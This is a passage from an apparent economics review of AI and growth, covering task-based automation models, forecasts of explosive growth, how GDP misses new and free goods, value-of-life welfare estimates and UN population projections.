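The shares add up to 1, so output also starts at 1. Now let the supply of one task, with income share s, become unlimited while everything else stays fixed. Its term falls to zero and the sum falls to 1−s. Output is then

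Y = (1−s)^(e/(e−1))

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this to software, which is about 2 percent of American GDP. If e is 1/2, the exponent is −1, and unlimited software multiplies output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. They also consider a much larger change, in which AI does half of all paid work without limit. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, so this work accounts for about one third of GDP.

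| Elasticity between tasks | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited supply of half of all paid work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 240% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 3,700% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, which gives a gain of a little under 20 percent in the last column. As the elasticity approaches 1, the gain grows without limit.

The assumption that everything else stays fixed matters a great deal in the larger case, because it leaves half the workforce with nothing to do. If these people moved to the remaining jobs, doubling the labour there, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be 48 percent. If the stock of machines and buildings also doubled, output would be 2.4 times its original level. The formula is a good guide for a small sector such as software, but for half of all work it gives only the gain before workers and investment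 adjust.

The effect on growth depends on how fast that adjustment happens. A rise to 2.4 times the original level adds about 19 percent a year if it takes five years and 3 percent a year if it takes thirty. This is Erdil and Besiroglu's third reason for expecting explosive growth, and it does not require faster invention. But to double the capital stock in five years, investment would have to start at nearly half of GDP, compared with about a fifth now. This assumes, as Jones and Tonetti do, that capital is worth 2.5 years of output and that 5 percent of it wears out each year.

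### What automation contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti use the same framework to measure automation's part in American growth since 1950. They assume that firms switch a task from people to machines when the costs are equal, so the switch itself saves nothing. The benefit comes afterwards, because machines keep improving and people mostly do not. TFP growth is then

baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

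where the baseline contains people's own improvement at their tasks and every other source of TFP growth. For private business from 1950 to 2023, they put the baseline at no more than −0.1 percent a year and the difference between machines and people at 3.6 percentage points or more. With capital's share at 0.35, that gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year, which is the actual rate.

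They then estimate that at least 87 percent of growth would have been lost if machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks after 1950. Machines would have got better only at the tasks they already did, and the work left to people would have held back the rest of the economy.

These results depend on an estimate of how many tasks machines had taken over at each date. Jones and Tonetti got theirs from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which listed the essential tasks in each industry and estimated how far each was automated. They call this a "heroic measurement". By this estimate, a third of tasks in private business were automated in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

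Their results are very sensitive to this rate. If the true rate was half as high, the lower bound on machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and nearly all growth could have come from the baseline. The results also depend on the elasticity. At 0.1 the lost growth falls to 57 percent, and at 0.5 it rises to 134 percent, meaning TFP would have shrunk without new automation. The estimates have also changed between drafts. The 87 percent figure is from March, but Jones and Tonetti had attributed around half of growth to automation a month earlier, according to Balsinde's summary of a February 2026 seminar, *Past Automation and Future AI*.

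Another reason the baseline looks too low is that it should include any gain from moving people into jobs that suit them better, and Jones had earlier attributed about 0.3 percentage points of annual growth to such moves. For the total to be −0.1, something else in the baseline must have been getting worse.

The 87 percent also includes decades of improvement in machines after they took over a task, so it is not the share of growth that came from replacing workers. Most of what a combine harvester adds to growth today, for example, comes from improvements made since the first ones. Jones and Tonetti also told ChatGPT to list only tasks that already existed at the start of the period and that people could in principle do, which excludes tasks such as imaging a living brain.

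### Simulating the next fifty years

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy spends part of its output on research, and they set m to 1 and p to −2. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so machines take over more tasks, output rises and research expands.

In the first set of simulations, machines keep improving at the pace of the past seventy years. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth. In the second set, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite by about 2060. This version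 starts in the early 2020s with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so the real economy was not on that path at the start.

Whether growth ever explodes depends on the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti approximate from the data as

(0.5 + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3

Here 0.5 is the yearly percentage by which people improve at their tasks, 3 is the initial growth of output, and 1.43 comes from the elasticity of 0.3. Growth explodes if the result is above 1. An automation rate of 1.7 percent a year gives 0.98 and a rate of 1.8 percent gives 1.02, so whether growth eventually explodes depends on a difference far smaller than the error in the estimate. The exact calculation gives 0.95, at which growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year. Reaching that rate would take so long that the distinction between settling and exploding hardly matters this century.

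In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, long-run growth depends on how many tasks are eventually automated, but the three paths look the same for the first 75 years. If all tasks are eventually automated, growth explodes. If 3 percent are never automated, growth falls to 0.5 percent. If the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth keeps rising for a very long time.

Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth may well accelerate, but that the large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. For example, a computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) interprets the essay as support for small effects in the medium term.

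### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way and that, in a textbook growth model, it can lead to an explosion of output. They list five conditions that would all have to hold for this to happen, and doubt that the real economy will meet them.

1. **Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.** Otherwise the slow industries become weak links.

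2. **People keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce.** If automated goods become cheap and spending moves to care, personal services or scarce land, rapid growth in the automated goods has little weight in GDP.

3. **Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.** Workers who lose their incomes may not be able to buy much.

4. **AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value.** Jones's essay gives a reason to worry about this one: in a chain of essential tasks, an attacker needs to break only one link, for instance the financial system.

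5. **AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.**

If each condition had a 60 percent chance and the conditions were independent, all five would hold with a probability of about 8 percent. They are not independent, since AI that could automate the whole economy could presumably do research too. The fifth may not be necessary for a few years of very fast growth, because rapid automation can produce that alone.

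Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely over the next ten to fifteen years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. That is already fast, since growth of 4.7 percent doubles income in 15 years. They have also bet that American real GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They would win even if growth reached 14 percent, so the bet tests the most extreme forecasts and provides little evidence about their own. Growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030 in the extreme scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026).

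### Are the bottlenecks overstated?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves every task according to a fixed pattern. In practice, firms would pay most to improve a task that holds up the whole economy, so research should move towards bottlenecks. The model also does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself. Coey adds that AI may raise p by helping scientists to find and combine earlier work, and m by helping them to direct their efforts better. The simulations keep both at their historical values.

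The point about directed research seems right, though how far it applies depends on why a task is a bottleneck. Money can speed up work on a robot hand, but it may do much less for a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years. Similarly, Benjamin Jones argues in a 2025 paper, which Bazzichi and colleagues summarise, that if some steps of scientific research are hard to improve, they limit what AI can add to discovery.

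Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that human work will soon stop being the weak link that limits growth. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth depends on, because general-purpose robots now mainly need ordinary hardware engineering and more training. On this view, growth reaches at least 30 percent a year by 2040, and energy becomes one of the new limits.

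This reasoning is sound in Jones and Tonetti's model, because once machines can do every task, output depends on machines alone and the elasticity no longer stops growth. The disagreement is then almost entirely about when general-purpose robots will arrive. Bayesian Investor extrapolates from rapid progress in software to physical work. Progress on computer tasks is well documented, but it is weaker evidence about physical tasks such as wiring a house.

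Other limits would remain even then. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who points out that growth of 3.5 percent a year would multiply world output about thirtyfold in a century, and that there aren't enough of the resources now in use to produce that much with present methods. At 30 percent a year, the same increase would take 13 years, which leaves little time to find substitutes.

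Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* reports simulations in which growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year at 50 to 70 percent. In the table above, unlimited supply of a third of the economy adds less than a fifth to output at an elasticity of 0.3. The two results are compatible because the table gives a one-time gain with all other inputs fixed, while Epoch AI simulates an economy that is still automating and investing. Growth in such an economy depends on how quickly the other inputs can increase.

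### Which numbers decide the dispute

The elasticity between tasks has the most research behind it, but most of that research is indirect because economists usually estimate the elasticity between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti treat the capital-labour elasticity as an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks, since firms can also respond to a change in costs by moving tasks from people to machines. They cite an average capital-labour estimate of 0.3 from a review of many studies, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Nordhaus read the evidence as close to 1. In the table above, raising the elasticity between tasks from 0.25 to 0.75 increases the gain from automating half of all work from 14 percent to 240 percent, so these estimates leave the size of the gain very uncertain.

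Jones and Tonetti offer more direct evidence. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have bought so much of it that its share rose. Nordhaus found that consumers spent a growing share of their budgets on information technology, so the pattern may not hold everywhere. The business figures also predate the data-centre boom. None of these estimates is specific to research, where tasks may be harder or easier to replace than in a factory.

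Economists know less about the returns to research, which differ more than thirtyfold between computer chips and crops. For AI software, the return may be above or below 1, depending on whether computing power counts as research effort. There are hardly any measurements of how much AI improves the choice of what to test, as opposed to the number of tests.

The speed of automation is probably the most important number and the least well measured. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automating 1.7 percent of remaining tasks a year produces a century of slow growth, while automating about 4 percent, as in the computer industry, produces explosive growth by 2060. Both rates come from a language model's reading of industrial history. They are still easier to check than the share of tasks that machines will never do, because in the slower simulations that share has no visible effect on growth for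 75 years. In this framework, a lasting rise in the economy-wide automation rate from 2 percent towards 4 would be the earliest sign that AI had departed from the historical pattern, but economists would need a better way to measure that rate than a language model's estimates.

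## New goods and what GDP fails to show

Growth models measure a technology's value mainly by its effect on real GDP. This works fairly well when the technology gives people more of what they already buy, but badly when it creates new goods. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, give the example of Nathan Rothschild, a wealthy banker who died of an infection in 1836. *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* (Faster, Please!) quotes their estimate that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure the infection today. Yet Rothschild's real income would still be far higher than that of almost anyone now alive.

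### How statisticians calculate real GDP

Nobody can add loaves of bread to phone calls directly. Statistical agencies therefore compare what people buy in two neighbouring years, using the same prices for both. This amounts to

growth of real GDP = sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

Suppose people spend 2 percent of their money on computers. If the quantity of computers grows 50 percent and the quantity of everything else grows 1 percent, GDP grows about 2 percent (0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 1).

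The agencies multiply these yearly growth rates together to get the level of real GDP. Economists call this chain-weighting, and each year's comparison uses up-to-date prices. Using the prices of a single base year instead gives absurd results over long periods. At the transistor prices of the early 1970s, one modern phone would count as many millions of dollars' worth of electronics. Chain-weighting avoids this, but it makes real GDP over a century a long product of growth rates, each for a different basket of goods, rather than a quantity of anything in particular.

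The best-known problem with measuring new goods occurs when they first appear. The electric bulb gave the same service as the candle far more cheaply, but a price index that tracks candles and bulbs separately misses the saving when a household switches from candles to bulbs. Nordhaus avoided this by pricing the light itself. The understatement he found, at least 900-fold, amounts to a little under 4 percent a year for nearly two centuries. Even a perfect index of the price of light would leave out the part of the benefit that economists call consumer surplus, which is the difference between what a good is worth to its buyer and what the buyer pays.

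### An example with two goods

In 2025 Trammell constructed an example in which new goods slow GDP for another reason, even though the statisticians make no mistake. Everyone's well-being, or utility, is

U = log(x1) + x2

where x1 is the quantity of an old good and x2 the quantity of a new one. An extra unit of the new good always adds 1 to utility. An extra unit of the old good adds 1/x1, so each unit is worth less than the one before.

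At first only the old good exists. Its output, x1, grows 2 percent a year, and so does GDP. In year 0, when x1 reaches 1, a breakthrough automates all production and makes the new good possible. The two goods take the same capacity to make, so from then on people put all their additional capacity into the new good, because another unit of the old one would add less than 1 to utility.

For the next 14 years, productivity in both goods grows 30 percent a year, continuously compounded. By the end, the economy can make e^(0.3 × 14), or about 67, units in total. People still choose 1 unit of the old good, so they buy about 66 units of the new one. GDP grows 30 percent a year, while the old good's share of spending shrinks from 100 percent to about 1.5 percent.

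After year 14, productivity in the old good doubles every year and productivity in the new good stops growing. Each year the price of the old good halves relative to the new one, people buy twice as much of it, and they spend the same amount on it as before. Its share of spending stays at 1/67, so

GDP growth = (1/67) × 100% + (66/67) × 0% ≈ 1.5% a year

| | Before year 0 | Years 0 to 14 | After year 14 |
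|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth, old good | 2% | 30% | 100% |
| Productivity growth, new good | – | 30% | 0% |
| Old good's share of spending | 100% | falls to 1/67 | 1/67 |
| GDP growth | 2% | 30% | 1.5% |

The American statistical agency would publish an even lower figure, about 1.1 percent, because it averages this calculation with one that uses end-of-year prices.

If nobody had invented the new good, GDP would have grown 30 percent a year for 14 years and then doubled every year. Over the first ten years of doubling, it would have risen 1,024-fold, whereas with the new good it rises 16 percent over the same period. Yet people would be much worse off, with utility of about 11 at the end of those ten years instead of about 73.

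Trammell and Jones get the same reversal with less extreme numbers. People start with only food, whose productivity grows 5 percent a year, and then someone invents the string quartet, whose productivity grows 1 percent a year. As people get their fill of food, they spend a growing share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent. Without string quartets, growth would have stayed at 5 percent, so the gap in GDP between the two worlds would widen without limit.

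### Is this only the drag from slow sectors?

A critic replied to Trammell that this is the familiar problem of Baumol's cost disease, in which spending moves towards sectors where productivity grows slowly and pulls average growth down. It is closely related to the weak links discussed in the previous section. The critic pointed out that the second good does not have to be new. If people had always been able to make it, but did not want any until they had enough of the first, GDP would slow in the same way. The slowdown comes from the shape of people's preferences, and there is no special reason for AI to cause it. Past growth already includes many such shifts in spending, so it should be a reasonable guide to future growth.

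Trammell accepts that the mechanism is much the same as Baumol's effect, but in his example GDP growth slows even though machines make everything. People who invoke Baumol's effect against forecasts of explosive growth usually point to a service that only humans can provide. The standard reply, that full automation would leave no such service, does not apply to his example. He also argues that it need not be a coincidence if the new good arrives alongside automation, because the same advances could make both possible.

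The example refutes the claim that GDP must explode once machines can do every task. It is much weaker as a forecast, because it needs a good that people want almost without limit and whose production stalls just as the production of everything else starts growing rapidly. If productivity in the new good grew even 5 percent a year, GDP growth after year 14 would start at about 6.4 percent. A permanent stall seems unlikely in an economy where machines also do the research, unless the good depends on something like land. Trammell himself would be surprised if the effect outweighed faster productivity growth, and thinks sufficiently advanced AI would more likely than not push world growth above 10 percent a year. New goods could also raise GDP growth if their production improved faster than average.

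### Steady growth from a steady flow of new goods

In the idea production function, steady growth requires either an ever-rising number of researchers or a p of exactly 1. The model in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) produces steady growth without either. Its population is constant and past discoveries don't help in making new ones (p = 0), so researchers invent the same number of goods every year. In the usual model, growth would then fade towards zero.

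Measured GDP nevertheless grows at a constant rate if three conditions hold. New goods keep arriving, each good becomes cheaper relative to newer ones as it ages (or improves at the same price), and people spend only a limited share of their money on very old goods. With a constant population, Horii's formula comes to

GDP growth = sum over all goods of (share of spending × rate at which the good gets cheaper relative to incomes)

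Suppose one new good arrives each year, stays on sale for 20 years and accounts for a twentieth of all spending during that time. Each good costs the same relative to incomes when it is new, then gets 2 percent cheaper every year, so people buy about 2 percent more of it. GDP grows 2 percent a year for ever, reaching 7.2 times its original level after a century. But people in year 100 still buy 20 goods in the same quantities as people in year 0, although the goods themselves are different.

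Horii argues that GDP tends to understate progress in such an economy. He compares GDP with the amount of money a person would need to be equally well off at the old prices, with only the old goods on sale. By this measure, someone who would refuse to live 200 years ago on any income has gained an infinite amount.

Trammell's *New Products and Long Term Welfare* makes the same point with an imaginary society that consumes only horses. Nordhaus had proposed valuing a new kind of product by finding the income at which people without it would be as content as they are with it on their actual income. But if no number of horses can make up for lacking a smartphone and everything else in a modern shop, no such income exists. A better price index cannot solve this, because "real consumption" is then no longer a single quantity that people had less of in 1500. The problem does not arise with every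 new product, since some, such as a loaf twice the size of the old one, give people nothing that more of the old product did not.

If much past growth came about in the way Horii describes, which is an open question, some common inferences from GDP are unsafe. Ian Morris objected to explosive growth on the grounds that the world lacks the resources to multiply its output thirtyfold by present methods. In Horii's model, however, GDP can rise thirtyfold without people using any more material. By the same reasoning, a century of steady 2 percent growth would not show that people's power over the physical world had grown exponentially.

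### Paying people to give things up

Free goods make GDP even harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson (2025), in *GDP-B*, uses photography to show how GDP can move in the wrong direction. People took 80 billion photos in 2000 and 1.6 trillion in 2021, while the price of a photo fell from about 50 cents to zero. Spending on film and developing almost disappeared. Sales of digital cameras then fell from 121 million in 2010 to 8 million in 2023, as people switched to phones.

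Hulten and Nakamura (2017), in *Accounting for Growth in the Age of the Internet*, extend growth accounting to cover such cases. Ordinary technical change lets producers make more output with the same labour and capital, while what they call output-saving technical change lets consumers get more satisfaction from the same output, as when online reviews help a shopper find a better product for the same money. They propose an expanded GDP, equal to conventional GDP plus the amount consumers would pay for these gains. If conventional GDP rises 1.5 percent in a year and such improvements are worth another 0.5 percent of GDP, expanded GDP rises 2 percent.

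It is hard to find out what consumers would pay. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) use experiments to do so in *GDP-B* (the B stands for benefits). They asked a representative sample of American internet users whether they would give up Facebook for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum. Participants knew that the researchers might hold them to their answer, so they had a reason to be truthful. The researchers derived a demand curve from the share who refused at each price. The median user wanted about $38 to give up Facebook for a month. Counting Facebook in this way adds 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points to annual growth from 2004 to 2017.

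Brynjolfsson and his co-authors valued smartphone cameras using an auction-like lottery in a Dutch university laboratory. Each participant named the smallest payment they would accept for going without the camera, and the researchers drew a price at random. If the price was at least as high as the participant's figure, the participant gave up the camera and received the drawn price. Nobody gains by exaggerating, because the figure a participant names affects only whether the exchange happens. The researchers estimate that improvements in smartphones add about 0.63 percentage points a year to welfare growth. This is more than half of recent TFP growth, a large effect to infer from a laboratory sample that does not represent any country's population.

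A later and larger study, carried out with Facebook's owner Meta, covered 40,000 people in 13 countries. The median user wanted $31 a month to leave Facebook, and the figure ranged from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway. The researchers selected about 800 participants for a real offer, and about 400 of them took the money and deactivated their accounts. Participants also ranked Facebook against other digital goods and against meeting friends in person, so the researchers could estimate dollar values for goods they could not take away. They valued ten digital goods at $2.5 trillion a year, about half of it in the United States. In Brynjolfsson's preliminary American results, 24 categories of digital goods are worth $900 a month to the average person, or 18 percent of income.

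These totals are hard to interpret because people value each category on the assumption that they keep the others. Online maps and search can partly replace each other, so losing both would be much worse than the two separate answers suggest. For goods that work only together, such as mobile internet and a messaging app, adding up the answers counts the same benefit twice. The $900 figure could therefore be too high or too low.

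The sums also may not always measure a benefit. Brynjolfsson cites research by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who found that lack of self-control accounts for 31 percent of social media use. A person may want $38 to leave Facebook partly out of habit, or because all their friends are still there, yet might be happy if everyone left at once.

### What free AI is worth

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users of AI tools whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for hypothetical payments of between $1 and $500.

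| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The surplus is far above the $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide were expected to pay for such tools in 2025. But half of the users would have given them up for less than $12 a month. The total depends heavily on the 12 percent who refused even $500. Each counts as $500, so together they account for about $60 of the $124.50 average. A higher maximum offer would have raised the estimate by an unknown amount.

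In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen estimates the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026, up 58 percent in a year. The increase since March came entirely from new users, as the average value per user fell slightly. The full year's increase equals about 0.2 percent of American GDP.

A different method gives an adjustment of similar size. Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, treat free content as barter. A household receives a search engine or a chatbot and gives its attention in return, by looking at advertisements or being a possible customer for the paid version. Nakamura and his co-authors value the content at what it costs to produce, as national accountants already do for government services. Including it raises US GDP growth by 0.04 percentage points a year between 1929 and 1995, 0.09 between 1995 and 2022, and 0.22 between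 2022 and 2025. According to BEA's *Estimating the Impact of “Free” AI Services on Growth and Productivity*, productivity growth in the last period rises by 0.18 points.

Production costs are easier to audit than survey answers, and they fit the existing accounts. But if a service costs $1 to run and is worth $10 to its user, the cost method records only $1. The two methods measure different things, so the similar size of their results is partly coincidence. Still, both suggest that leaving out free AI services has so far lowered measured growth by a few tenths of a percentage point a year. That is more than CBO's whole adjustment for AI, but far too little to mean that GDP has missed an economic transformation.

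Researchers also cannot run choice experiments on people in the past. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues acknowledge that nobody recorded what radio or television was worth to people when it was new. His group has tried to fill such gaps by having language models answer as people in earlier years would have. For Facebook since 2016, the models' median answers do not differ significantly from those of real participants, though the models may have been trained on some of the published results.

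### Inferring well-being from the value of life

Instead of pricing individual goods, Trammell and Jones start from the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount of money people give up for a small fall in their risk of death, divided by that fall. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000, the VSL is $1,000 / 0.0001, or $10 million. They then use the VSL to estimate well-being in three steps.

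1. A person who dies loses all the utility they expected from the rest of their life. Call this W. Cutting the risk of death by 1 in 10,000 is then worth W/10,000. The person pays for it in dollars, each of which would otherwise have bought u units of utility. The most they will pay per unit of risk is therefore VSL = W/u, which means that W = VSL × u.

2. Nobody can observe u, but saving decisions reveal how it changes. A dollar saved today earns interest at a rate i, and people discount later utility at a rate r. They are content with the amount they save only if a dollar is worth the same to them spent or saved, and this requires u to grow at the rate r − i. If interest is 5 percent and r is 1 percent, the value of an extra dollar must be falling by about 4 percent a year.

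3. Combining the two gives growth of W = growth of VSL + r − i.

The main advantage of this formula is that every term can be in ordinary dollars. It needs no price index, so nobody has to decide how much of an older good equals a smartphone. It also includes anything that makes life more worth living, such as cleaner air or political freedom.

For the VSL, Trammell and Jones use estimates by Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn, who compared wages in safe and dangerous jobs in American census data from 1940 to 1980. They link these to the $13.7 million that the US Department of Transportation used in 2024. The VSL then grows 6.0 percent a year on average. With r at 1 percent and interest at 4.7 percent,

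growth of W = 6.0 + 1 − 4.7 = 2.3% a year

which makes lifetime utility about seven times as high in 2024 as in 1940. If the VSL instead rose exactly in line with income, utility is about five times as high.

The standard method applies a fixed formula with diminishing returns to the growth of real consumption. Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, uses the logarithm of consumption divided by $1,000 a year, roughly the global poverty line, and finds that utility rose by a factor of only 1.9. One explanation for the gap is that new goods have kept giving people better things to spend money on, so an extra dollar lost value more slowly than the formula implies.

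### How much depends on the interest rate

Trammell and Jones base their interest rate on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. Investors accept a low return on these because they are easy to sell, so ordinary saving decisions probably reflect a higher rate. The baseline therefore adds 1 percentage point to the Treasury bill rate. The table shows the result for other choices, assuming that the VSL rises in line with income.

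| Interest rate | Lifetime utility in 2024 (1940 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
| Plus 1 point (baseline) | 5.1 |
| Plus 2 points | 2.2 |
| Plus 3 points | 1.0 |
| Plus 4 points | 0.4 |

Each extra point on the interest rate takes a point off the yearly growth of utility, which divides the result by 2.3 over 84 years. Trammell and Jones note that if the true rate is 4 points above the Treasury bill rate, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. Hardly anyone would believe that, and a critic could fairly conclude that the method or its inputs are wrong. A difference of 1.2 points a year is enough to turn a fivefold rise into a doubling. Economists disagree by more than that about which interest rate governs people's saving, because shares have historically returned several points more than Treasury bills and it is unclear how much of the difference is payment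 for risk. The result is just as sensitive to the discount rate r, which Trammell and Jones assume.

The results by period are a further reason for caution. In the version based on Costa and Kahn, all of the gain comes before 1980, and utility then falls by 0.5 percent a year, or about a fifth in total. It is hard to believe that life became a fifth worse in the decades that brought the internet and effective treatment for HIV. The fall more likely comes from joining two sources that estimate the VSL differently. Trammell had warned that, for this reason, official figures might reveal little about the trend.

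The estimates up to 1980 use a more consistent method, but they cover only young men with some high-school education, and Trammell lists several possible explanations other than a rapid rise in well-being. The VSL may have grown more slowly than Costa and Kahn estimate. People may have become more afraid of death for reasons unrelated to their quality of life, such as a loss of belief in heaven. They may have come to see dangerous jobs as more dangerous. Or an extra dollar may have lost value faster than savers expected, for example because they were saving against another Great Depression that never came. He counts the result as weak evidence for all of these explanations, since the gap seems too large for any one of them to explain alone.

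Faster, Please! reports that Trammell and Jones call their calculation "just suggestive" and hope the value of a statistical life (VSL) will pick up benefits of AI that GDP misses. The VSL might do this, but not reliably. A new good that made an extra dollar much more useful could lower the VSL while making everyone better off, because people would rather spend the dollar on that good than on safety.

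### What a forecast of GDP can say

Some of these arguments are poor reasons to expect slow growth. In their review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu find it somewhat implausible that AI's output would largely escape measurement. Statistical agencies would have to make large, predictable errors and never correct them, and studies of GDP estimates in leading economies have generally found those estimates unbiased. This is a good reply to the claim that an explosion of ordinary output would go unrecorded, but it does not address Trammell's example, in which the agencies apply their formula correctly and growth is 1.5 percent.

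How much this matters depends on what the forecast is for. A budget office needs to forecast market incomes because those are what the government can tax. The government can't tax the value a user gets from a free chatbot, even if it is worth $124 a month to them, to pay interest on the national debt, so GDP is close to the right measure for CBO.

It is less suitable for the social cost of carbon. Those calculations discount future damage partly because richer descendants will get less benefit from an extra dollar. In Trammell's model, how much less depends on where growth comes from:

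interest rate = r + c × (growth of consumption − growth in the range of products)

where c measures how quickly people tire of more of the same. If growth consists only of larger quantities, an extra dollar loses value quickly. If the range of products widens as fast as consumption grows, an extra dollar is worth as much to our descendants as to us, and their greater wealth is no reason to discount their losses. A projection of income per person to 2300 gives no indication of which of these futures it describes.

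A forecast of fast GDP growth is more informative about how far technology will change the world than a forecast of slow growth. GDP cannot grow 30 percent a year for long unless the things people spend most of their money on are multiplying rapidly, but growth of 2 percent could accompany stagnation, ordinary progress or the arrival of goods as important as antibiotics. Economists who forecast 2 percent in a survey may therefore expect any of these. Forecasts of physical quantities, such as energy use per person or the death rate from infections, would distinguish these possibilities better, and they do not depend on a price index.

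## Technologies that change length of life, population and catastrophic risk

Death rates can be measured without a price index, and demographers have forecast them for about a century. These forecasts matter for growth because every projection of total output starts from how many people will be alive. An engineered pandemic or a drug that slowed ageing would change that number. In a growth model, both act mainly through L, the number of workers and researchers, which forecasters usually take from a separate population projection.

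### How the United Nations projects births and deaths

The best-known population projections come from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). Its statisticians start with women's life expectancy in each country:

next year's life expectancy = this year's + the expected gain at this level + a random term

The expected gain in life expectancy is small in countries with very high mortality, larger while a country is bringing infections and infant deaths under control, and small again once most deaths come from chronic disease in old age. The statisticians simulate 10,000 paths per country and take the average. They get men's life expectancy by subtracting a projected gap from women's.

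At the highest levels of life expectancy, they hold the expected gain to about 0.125 years per year. They chose this figure because the oldest recorded age at death among women in countries such as Sweden and Norway has risen at about that rate since 1970, and average lifespan cannot rise faster than maximum lifespan indefinitely. The figure is reasonable, but it comes from a period when nobody had a treatment that slowed ageing.

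The statisticians project births by a similar method. They assume that each country's fertility falls from a high level and then fluctuates around a long-run level, which they infer from 39 countries and territories where the decline has already ended. The average long-run level is 1.62 births per woman in 2100, well below the roughly 2.1 that would keep a population constant. In the resulting projection, world population peaks at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falls to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. The United Nations puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from 30 percent a decade earlier (ThePrint, *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*), so population forecasts can evidently change a great deal in ten years without any new technology.

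None of the UN's thirteen scenarios allows for a medical breakthrough. Eight differ only in fertility, and in all thirteen mortality either follows the central projection or stays at its 2024 level. Someone who expected a technology to raise births could use the high-fertility scenario, which adds half a child per woman, but there is no equivalent for a drug that lengthens life. The simulated paths do not provide one either, because the limit on expected gains applies to all of them.

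The projections do include the spread of existing medicine. For example, the United Nations (UN) assumes that in most countries with serious HIV epidemics, antiretroviral treatment will reach at least 90 percent of the adults who need it by 2050. The UN left 2020 and 2021 out of the data for its life expectancy model because of COVID-19, so its projected ranges are a poor guide to pandemic risk.

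### Ceilings on life expectancy

Demographers have repeatedly underestimated the upper limit to life expectancy. In 1928, when American life expectancy was about 57, Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could reach with the knowledge of the time and calculated a ceiling of 64.75 years. But Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) point out in *Broken limits to life expectancy* that non-Maori women in New Zealand had already reached 65.93 years in 1921. In 1990 Jay Olshansky and colleagues wrote that life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 more years without a breakthrough against ageing, but Japanese women passed that limit in 1996. On average, populations passed the ceilings published between 1928 and 1990 within five years of publication.

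Women's life expectancy in the country where it was highest rose by almost three months a year, from about 45 in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan 160 years later. Oeppen and Vaupel suggested extending this trend, which would take the highest national figure to 100 by about 2060.

Dublin and Olshansky both said their limits would hold only without radical innovation. That condition only partly excuses their error, since ordinary progress was enough to exceed Olshansky's 1990 limit by 1996, without any new way to slow ageing. Official forecasts without an explicit ceiling were also too low. In 1997 Japan officially forecast a life expectancy of 82.95 years for 2050, a level it reached within about fifteen years.

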